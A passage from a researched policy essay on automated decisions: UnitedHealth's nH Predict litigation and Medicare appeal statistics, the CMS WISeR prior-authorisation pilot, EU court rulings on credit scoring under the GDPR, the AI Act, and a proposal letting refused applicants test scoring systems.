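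The claim about pressure on staff comes from the news site STAT, which reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could hardly ever act on a judgment that differed from the algorithm's, but if it applied to the average across a caseload, they could have balanced a longer stay with a shorter one.

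UnitedHealthcare says medical directors make its coverage decisions following Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool, nH Predict, to suggest care and help families plan, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). A naviHealth spokesman called the tool "a guide" in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. Part of the allegation could still be true, because a medical director can sign every refusal yet rarely depart from the tool's estimate. Records of how often directors allowed more days than nH Predict projected would help show whether this happened.

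In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs should have finished the appeals process first. The plaintiffs replied that nobody can finish it, because the company approves any appeal that reaches a late stage. Australia's welfare department avoided a public ruling on Robodebt in much the same way, by accepting each defeat at the tribunal.

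In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the judge refused two of seven requests, including one for documents on staff incentives. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports only one refusal. If National Law Review is right, the plaintiffs will find it harder to prove the allegation about the 1% target.

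The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to present experts in support of a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence about premiums. No ruling on the class action appears to have been reported by mid-November 2026, and no court has decided whether nH Predict led to wrongful refusals.

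### What the Senate investigation found

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its Democratic majority staff published the results in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, and the rise accelerated after naviHealth began managing this care.

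UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of the process in the same years. In early 2021 it tested a model that sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to an internal committee's minutes, the extra refusals were based on evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have caught real mistakes, but this is the company's own explanation, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked it.

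The investigators also found a January 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator uses nH Predict to decide the best placement for a patient still in hospital. This use fits poorly with the description of the tool as a planning guide, though it concerns where a patient should go, not when payment should stop. The investigators did not claim to have shown that software caused the rise in refusals. They wrote that the data were troubling whether the refusals came from predictive technology or human discretion. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the timing can't separate their effects.

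In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to drop doubtful denials before sending them, or to deny coverage to people who are unlikely to appeal. The documents described in the report's summary do not show which use the group intended.

### What a high success rate on appeal can prove

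The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that about 90% of appeals succeed. At those rates, if an insurer refuses 10,000 people, 20 appeal and 18 win on average. The share of refusals that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the insurer was right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 99.98%, if it was wrong about all of them.

The appeal figures don't narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal if their doctors say they are sure to win, which would make 90% too high an estimate for everyone else. But the sickest patients may have the strongest claims to care and the least energy to appeal, which would make it too low.

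More generally, let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between

*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

Official figures show a far higher appeal rate than the lawsuit's 0.2%. The most recent figures for post-acute care come from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report. The health policy research organisation KFF summarised both in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The latest rates for all services together cover the whole of 2024 and come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53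 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% to 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% to 77.0% |

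The last column is calculated from the two before it. Even with these higher appeal rates, the ranges are too wide to say whether wrong refusals are the exception or the norm.

naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These were decisions about admission, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when payment stops, so the 97% is not an error rate for nH Predict.

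A reversal also doesn't always mean that the refusal was wrong. The insurer decides the first appeal, and by then the doctor may have sent a document that was missing from the request. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may find it easier to grant them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility refusals that patients appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. Either nearly all of those refusals were wrong or the company had little interest in defending them. In both cases, a UnitedHealth patient who appealed was almost certain to get the care, but 82% of the patients refused by the 19 insurers didn't appeal.

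### What a random audit adds

A random sample of refusals includes people who never appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes HHS OIG's review of a sample of 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers refused during one week in June 2019. Coding experts read the case files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

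AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the sample "extraordinarily small", according to a legal commentary that Pandya co-wrote. It pointed out that the auditors had raised concerns about only 33 of 247 requests. A simple random sample of 247 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 9% and 18%, which is far more informative than a range from 9% to 98%. The bigger weakness is that the sample is seven years old and combines all services, including many where refusals are uncontroversial.

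In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed a little over 6% of refusals. If 13% of refusals were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes. The 6% and 13% figures come from slightly different groups of insurers, so the comparison is rough.

The audit also identified reasons for the insurers' errors. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as demanding an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said that the file lacked documentation when its medical records were sufficient. A more careful reading would have fixed those cases, since the problem was not a partial record.

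A new audit of only 250 randomly chosen nursing facility refusals that nobody appealed would narrow the range of 17% to 99% to about ten percentage points. Auditors could do the same for each contractor and check a sample of approvals to see how much unnecessary care is approved. The inspector general has asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to collect data on individual requests by type of care and contractor. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, though it expects to require more detailed data from all plans in 2027.

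### Why patients don't appeal

Good survey evidence on this is hard to find, but the cases suggest several reasons, starting with illness. Robby Martin's father, who was 82 and recovering from a broken back, had his coverage cut off several times, and Martin described the appeals as exhausting. His father went home and died after a fall. Martin is one of the plaintiffs, so this is the family's account.

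Patients also can't wait for care after a hospital stay. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients owe a daily charge for the extra time in hospital. A family may instead take the patient home, or pay for care and hope to be reimbursed. The average nursing facility stay costs traditional Medicare $16,000, so many families can't risk paying for it themselves.

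Patients may not know what they would have to disprove. naviHealth told the employees who took doctors' calls not to guide the doctors or give them answers to its information-gathering questions. This rule could stop doctors from tailoring their answers to the criteria, but it also makes it harder for them to work out which missing fact led to a refusal.

Appeal rates in 2024 ranged from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. They also rise with the price of the care, from 18% for nursing facilities to 36% for long-term care hospitals, where a stay costs $43,000 on average. Hospitals may help more with expensive cases, or patients may think the effort worthwhile when more is at stake. Some people don't appeal because the refusal was right, or because they are content with care at home.

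### The case for prior review

A doctor who is paid for each treatment has a reason to recommend too many. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of American health spending. Some of this waste harms patients directly, because unnecessary injections and implants carry risks. Checking before treatment also spares patients a bill for something that Medicare later refuses to cover.

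Traditional Medicare offers some of the best evidence for this. From 2014, CMS tested prior authorisation for regular non-emergency ambulance journeys. The test saved about $650 million over four years and met the conditions for national expansion, which included maintaining access and quality. AHIP makes a similar case about post-acute care. Its spokesman said the inspector general's 2026 reports ignored well-documented concerns about wide variations in cost and quality, according to Connole.

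Software can speed up the easy cases. Insurers approve more than nine in ten Medicare Advantage requests in full, and a patient whose request obviously qualifies gains nothing from waiting for a nurse to read the file. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, one machine-assisted system cut the average review by six to ten minutes.

These are good reasons to review treatment, but they don't justify refusing a patient coverage and then reversing the decision as soon as she objects. The insurers' case looks stronger for long-term care hospitals, where they refuse most requests and win most appeals, than for nursing facilities, where they lose nearly all appeals.

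### WISeR: contractors who earn a share of the savings

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI and machine learning to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. It works like this:

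1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the company responsible for the state.
2. The company approves or refuses it, and is supposed to do so within three days. A human clinician must review every refusal.
3. A doctor who skips this step can treat the patient anyway, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.
4. A doctor can't appeal straight after a refusal. As DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains, an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim.

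Requiring a clinician for refusals but not approvals directs human attention to the decisions where a mistake harms the patient most. The clinician can change the result, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that she also needs enough time, and information that the machine lacked. A conversation with the treating doctor could provide that information. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, doctors in Arizona reported waiting on the phone for more than an hour to arrange a conversation that then took place weeks later. CMS does not appear to have published how often clinicians overrule the software.

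The companies earn a percentage of the savings attributed to their work. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS normally uses regional contractors to process claims and covers the cost of their reviews, so the contractors earn nothing extra from a refusal. WISeR companies lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS reduces their pay if they score badly on quality.

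The loss of payment is a weak deterrent when few people appeal. In 2022, patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare. At that rate, a company that earned $100 for each claim Medicare didn't pay would keep the fee in about 94 of every 100 wrong refusals, even if every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeded. To cancel the gain, CMS would have to fine the company about $1,460 for each successful appeal, on top of taking back the fee. The real incentive is smaller, because a company also earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request and Medicare pays. Still, DLA Piper points out that when CMS paid earlier auditors contingency fees, their refusals led to a large backlog of appeals.

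### WISeR's first year

CMS soon found fault with several of the companies. In February it told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. In March it wrote to Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility and said it had largely fixed the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults had not affected clinical reviews. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for slow reviews.

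The letters are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Its account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and refusals and reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the letters from the first three months, which do not establish that patients lost care they needed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Patients in pain are worse off for that delay even if the procedure is eventually approved.

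Official results are limited. Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt. The rate in Medicare Advantage is above 90%, but that comparison is imperfect because CMS chose the treatments WISeR covers on suspicion of waste. A fairer comparison is with traditional Medicare's existing prior authorisation programmes, which approved about 77% of requests in 2024. A CMS official said he expected some variation at the start, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

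Congress has come close to stopping the WISeR pilot. In May the GAO found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, two health researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. An audit of refusals would answer only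 part of that question, because some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting authorization. To find out whether those doctors' patients needed treatment, researchers would have to compare how many similar patients in the six states and elsewhere were still in pain months later.

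## Credit scores in the European Union: the right to a human decision and an explanation

When a European bank refuses someone a loan because of a credit score, it may be unclear who made the decision. The bank may say that it didn't calculate the score, and the agency that did may say that it didn't refuse the loan. Disputes involving two people who got answers like these reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which settles what EU law means. One had wanted a loan, and the other a phone contract for €10 a month.

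Both relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Articles 22 and 15

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The CJEU treats the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. There are three exceptions:

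- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must include similar safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

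The "right to a human decision" is narrower than its name suggests, because where an exception applies, the first decision may be automated and the person can ask for a human afterwards.

Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean either a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result.

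### A loan refusal in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. It predicts how likely people are to pay their debts by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and looking at how those others behaved. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the inputs and their weights secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

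In December 2023 the CJEU answered that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produces that result by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. The result affects the person significantly, because a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

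The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

This partly answers Ben Green's worry that an organisation can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button. Even when a bank employee approves each refusal by hand, the score counts as an automated decision if the employee almost always follows it. However, the CJEU took from the Wiesbaden court the premise that lenders follow the score in "almost all cases". PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the German court had worded its question as if the score did play a determining role. In later cases, someone has to prove that the score plays that role.

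The ruling also makes human review awkward, because if SCHUFA made the decision, SCHUFA has to provide the human reviewer. The reviewer can correct an entry or recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan.

OQ won on the explanation. IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, reports that the Wiesbaden court found SCHUFA's answer too general. SCHUFA must explain the methods it used for her individual profile, and the commissioner must make it do so but can choose how. The case number matches the one JD Supra gives for the case that went to the CJEU. IHK Saarland dates the judgment 19 December 2025, seven years after her complaint. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, which seems to describe the same judgment, dates it a month earlier and gives the score as 85.96%.

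If that score was simply a probability, about 86 of every 100 people like her would have paid. A lender might still reasonably refuse all of them. If it earns €100 on each loan that is repaid and loses €1,000 on each one that isn't, lending to all 100 would earn €8,600 and lose €14,000. With those amounts, the lender can expect to make money only on people whose chance of repaying is above about 91%. Even if the score is perfectly accurate, refusing all 100 means turning away 86 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 14 who wouldn't. Someone who would have repaid may therefore receive an explanation that reveals no mistake.

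The Court of Justice also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. SCHUFA may need such a law because it has no loan contract with the people it scores. Germany's existing provision regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it also covered producing them. The government drafted a replacement, but the bill lapsed, according to Blasek (2025).

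### A €10 phone contract in Austria

The second applicant, CK in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford the €10 a month. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

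The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the federal administrative court found that she could not understand her score from this. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

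The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check, because the agency's account of its decision did not match the decision. The information CK received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal found her not creditworthy.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of their own result. It reasoned that people who don't understand a decision can't make good use of their right to contest it. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

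Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. They also noted that checking whether the data are correct falls under a separate part of Article 15, the general right to see one's data.

If an agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case. Austria had a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

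CK could then return to the Vienna court with a much stronger case. She could demand the assessment behind the refusal, and the agency had to explain why it differed from the one she had received. But more than five years after the 2019 ruling, she was still in a dispute about the explanation. The judgment does not require the phone company to give her a contract.

### Who can use these rights

The Austrian authority wrote to the trade body for financial services 12 days after the judgment to alert its members (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Later that year it gave a scoring agency four weeks to disclose which of another complainant's data it had used, the statistical principles behind the score and the significance of each input. The decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), requires more than a statement about the effect of changing one input. The authority refused the complainant's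 other request, to ban automated decisions about an energy contract.

Agencies can still try to deny that they make decisions. An Austrian court rejected this argument from one agency because the agency's clients relied substantially on its scores, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. But there must be an actual decision, and in June 2026 Austria's supreme administrative court, in VwGH (2026), rejected the view that a possible effect on the person is enough. On this reading, a woman who wants to know how an agency scores her before she applies for a flat can get her data but has no right to know the logic behind her score.

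An applicant who is refused has to show that the score largely determined the refusal, and the landlord or bank holds the evidence. PayTechLaw reports that a court in Bamberg inferred the score's role in March 2025 from bank letters and from the commercial use of SCHUFA's score. Under another German ruling, in the database Gesetze Bayern (2025), an organisation meets its duty to provide information once it declares its answer complete. That approach would have done little to help CK, who seems to have received a wrong answer.

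The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants the law to presume that scores play a decisive role wherever companies use them. It also wants companies that refuse someone, or offer them worse terms, to disclose the score, who calculated it and what part it played. Such disclosure would help more people than further rulings on what "meaningful" means, because the company that refused someone knows why and would have to tell them.

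### How a true explanation can hide a mistake

The CJEU suggested what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person that they would have been accepted if X had been different. Such an explanation is short and doesn't reveal the formula, but it can be true without helping the person find the mistake.

Suppose a man moved out of a shared flat a year ago, but the electricity company kept his name on the account. His former flatmates didn't pay the bill, and the company reported the debt as his. He now applies for a loan from a lender that accepts anyone with a credit score of at least 60 points.

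| Input | On file | Points | In reality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 1 year | 0 | 1 year | 0 |
| Age of oldest bank account | 8 years | 25 | 8 years | 25 |
| Credit applications in the past year | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Unpaid debts | 1 | 5 | none | 40 |
| **Total** | | **50** | | **85** |

Two years at an address earns 15 points, which would have raised his score to 65. The lender can therefore truthfully tell him, "If you had lived at your address for two years, you would have been accepted." He might conclude that he has to wait a year. But the real fault is the electricity debt, and without it he would have scored 85 without living there any longer.

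"With no unpaid debts, you would have been accepted" is equally true, and would have led the applicant directly to the mistake in his record. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which of the two he receives. If he also asks for his data, he will see the debt and can dispute it, so he needs both the explanation and the data that Article 15 entitles him to.

Now suppose the debt is his and every entry is correct. He has also paid his rent on time for nine years, which would reassure a lender, but nobody reports rent to the agency and it isn't an input to the score. An explanation of how changed inputs would affect his score will therefore never include rent. He can only raise it with a person who has the power to consider it.

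The scoring rule may also be at fault. SCHUFA used to count each credit enquiry and each resulting contract separately, so a single purchase could lead to several deductions from someone's score. PwC Legal explains that SCHUFA's new score counts enquiries within 28 days as one. Under the old method, a careful shopper might have learned, correctly, that fewer enquiries would have improved her score, but changing the rule was the better remedy.

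SCHUFA's new score uses only 12 factors, whereas its earlier scores for different industries used more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek. With 12 factors, an agency can show people every input, the points for each, and every change to a single factor that would have altered the result. This explanation would fit on a page and be far better than one sentence.

### One score, many lenders

SCHUFA gathers data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, phone companies, insurers and utilities. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* describes a man who could neither rent a home nor get insurance because of his score. A court in Bremen awarded him €1,000 in damages.

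When companies share a score, they repeat its mistakes about the same person. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 will be wrongly refused by all five. If all five use the same score and the same cut-off, one in ten will. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the mistakes all affect the same people, who have no other lender to try.

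In practice, lenders set different cut-offs and some use their own data, so the effect is usually weaker. The man with the electricity debt could wait a year and get his loan with 65 points. But the false debt would stay on file, and a landlord who required 70 would still turn him away.

A shared score also makes errors easier to correct. If he gets the debt deleted at the agency, the correction reaches every company that uses the score, whereas five separate files would need five complaints. An effective way to correct records is therefore more useful at the agency than at any single lender.

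### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles matter most for credit scores.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who benefits |
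|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse its output | The deployer's staff |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them | Staff and affected people |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | People who believe a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights |

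Article 86 of the AI Act covers some people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. If a loan officer weighs a credit score and two payslips before refusing a loan, a human has really made the decision, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 still applies, because the decision was based partly on the system's output. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

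The duty to tell people about a system is useful because they can't ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about, as British asylum applicants have found with the case summaries. The oversight duties are harder to judge, because experiments suggest that reviewers need enough time and information that the machine didn't have, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require either.

None of this helps a loan applicant yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that year postponed them. The duties for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date is less clear. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter,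 so applicants probably can't count on it before December 2027 either.

The Act also applies only to AI, not to purely rule-based systems. None of the three articles would apply to a system like Robodebt in the EU, but the GDPR would.

### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the British change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, separately from the AI Act postponement, to rewrite Article 22. The new text would state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then automate loan decisions without having to show that its staff couldn't make them.

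The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde said in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the package went well beyond technical changes, and it expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years. If so, the present wording will remain until at least the end of 2027. The estimate could be too long, because the AI Act postponement moved much faster.

The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the British version of Article 22 and generally allows significant automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation can't avoid these safeguards by having an employee approve decisions without looking at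 them.

The practical difference between the EU and British rules may be small for a bank's own loan decisions, because an EU bank that can rely on the contract exception owes its customers much the same safeguards after the decision. The difference is larger for an agency like SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. In the EU, OQ can argue that SCHUFA had no right to produce the score without human involvement, whereas under the British rule she would mostly have to argue about whether the score was right.

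### A right to test the system

The proposal in Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, starts from the same weakness as the electricity example: the organisation controls the explanation. Stewart argues that people need evidentiary rights, meaning access to material with which they can check a decision for themselves. That includes confirming that the system processed their data correctly, comparing their treatment with similar cases and testing the system with changed inputs. For the tests, he proposes this procedure:

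1. Within 30 days of a refusal, the person asks for access to a test version of the system. It has to be the same version that made the decision.
2. They submit up to 50 variations of their own application. The system returns scores and rankings but doesn't reveal its formula.
3. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests covers characteristics such as age and sex, and the person can use the rest to follow up their own suspicions.
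4. If a change that shouldn't matter makes a large difference, the person can appeal. Stewart suggests, for example, a change that turns a refusal into an acceptance, or one that moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
5. The organisation then has to justify the difference. The result doesn't change automatically.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 but needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. An explanation written by the employer probably wouldn't have mentioned that the graduation year affected her score.

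Stewart cites 168 legal disputes over algorithms in support of the proposal. Among those with an outcome, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while people without such evidence won one of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

Those numbers show that people who win usually had evidence, but not how many more would win if everyone could run tests. Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and a strong case may be what persuades a judge to grant access. In borderline cases, he recorded "partial access" if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and "none" if their claims stayed general. This adds to the problem because specific claims tend to win anyway.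 One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access are still undecided.

CK's dispute supports the proposal better, although it is only one case. The explanation she received seems to have been false. If she could have submitted her own data to the system and seen it reject her, she would have had proof of that right away.

Testing would help the man with the electricity debt if he thought to run a test with the debt removed. The standard tests might not include that one, so he would still need the list of inputs. Even 50 tests would not help him with the nine years of rent, because he can change the value of an input but can't add a new one.

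### Objections to testing

If people can test a score, they may learn to cheat it. Stewart replies that 50 tests are too few to map a complex system, which is plausible for a model with hundreds of inputs but not true of a simple score. Someone who knew that the score in the table adds up points could find a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 32 years in five tests by halving the range each time. They could work out all four inputs in about 20 tests. Applicants could also pool their results.

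How much this matters depends on what people can do with the knowledge. Someone who learns that unpaid debts lower their credit score may pay them off and become a better borrower, whereas knowing which transactions trigger a fraud alert helps a fraudster avoid detection. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests. Organisations could also cheat by making the system behave better during tests than in real use, as some carmakers did with emissions. He suggests unannounced audits and records that show whether the tested system differs from the one in use.

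**Trade secrets.** The tests reveal only results, but if a score is simple, someone could work out most of the formula from them. An agency that spent years on its method has some reason to object, since a competitor could pose as a refused applicant. Following the CJEU's approach, a regulator could address this by running the tests on the person's behalf and reporting what it found. SCHUFA's move to 12 factors that consumers can understand also suggests that a credit agency can do business with much less secrecy than it once claimed to need. That move doesn't show whether the simpler score predicts as well as the old ones, and if it is less accurate, more people would be wrongly refused.

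Stewart compares the cost of his proposal with that of disputes over American credit reports, which people have been able to file since 1970. About 4% of credit-active consumers, or 8 million people, file one each year. Each dispute costs $5 to $10, for a total of $40 million to $80 million a year, or 20 to 40 cents for each of the 200 million consumers. Testing would probably cost more per case, because the company has to keep old versions of its model running and answer the appeals. Even at ten times the cost per case, it would come to $2 to $4 per consumer a year, if no more people used it than dispute their credit reports.

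Low use is also a weakness, and the people best able to think of useful tests are probably those who already know how to complain. Stewart accepts this and suggests publicly funded services that run tests for people, as well as standard tests that run on request and produce a plain-language report.

Other people's privacy is hardly an objection to tests in which applicants change their own inputs, since these reveal nothing about anyone else, but it does affect comparisons with similar cases. The list of scores that the expert in CK's case wanted would have covered a year of other people's results, and removing the names might not hide a neighbour with an unusual combination of age, address and income. Under the CJEU's ruling, a judge can examine such a list and decide how much of it the applicant may see. This protects the neighbour, but it sends the applicant back to court, where CK had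 already spent years over a €10 phone contract.
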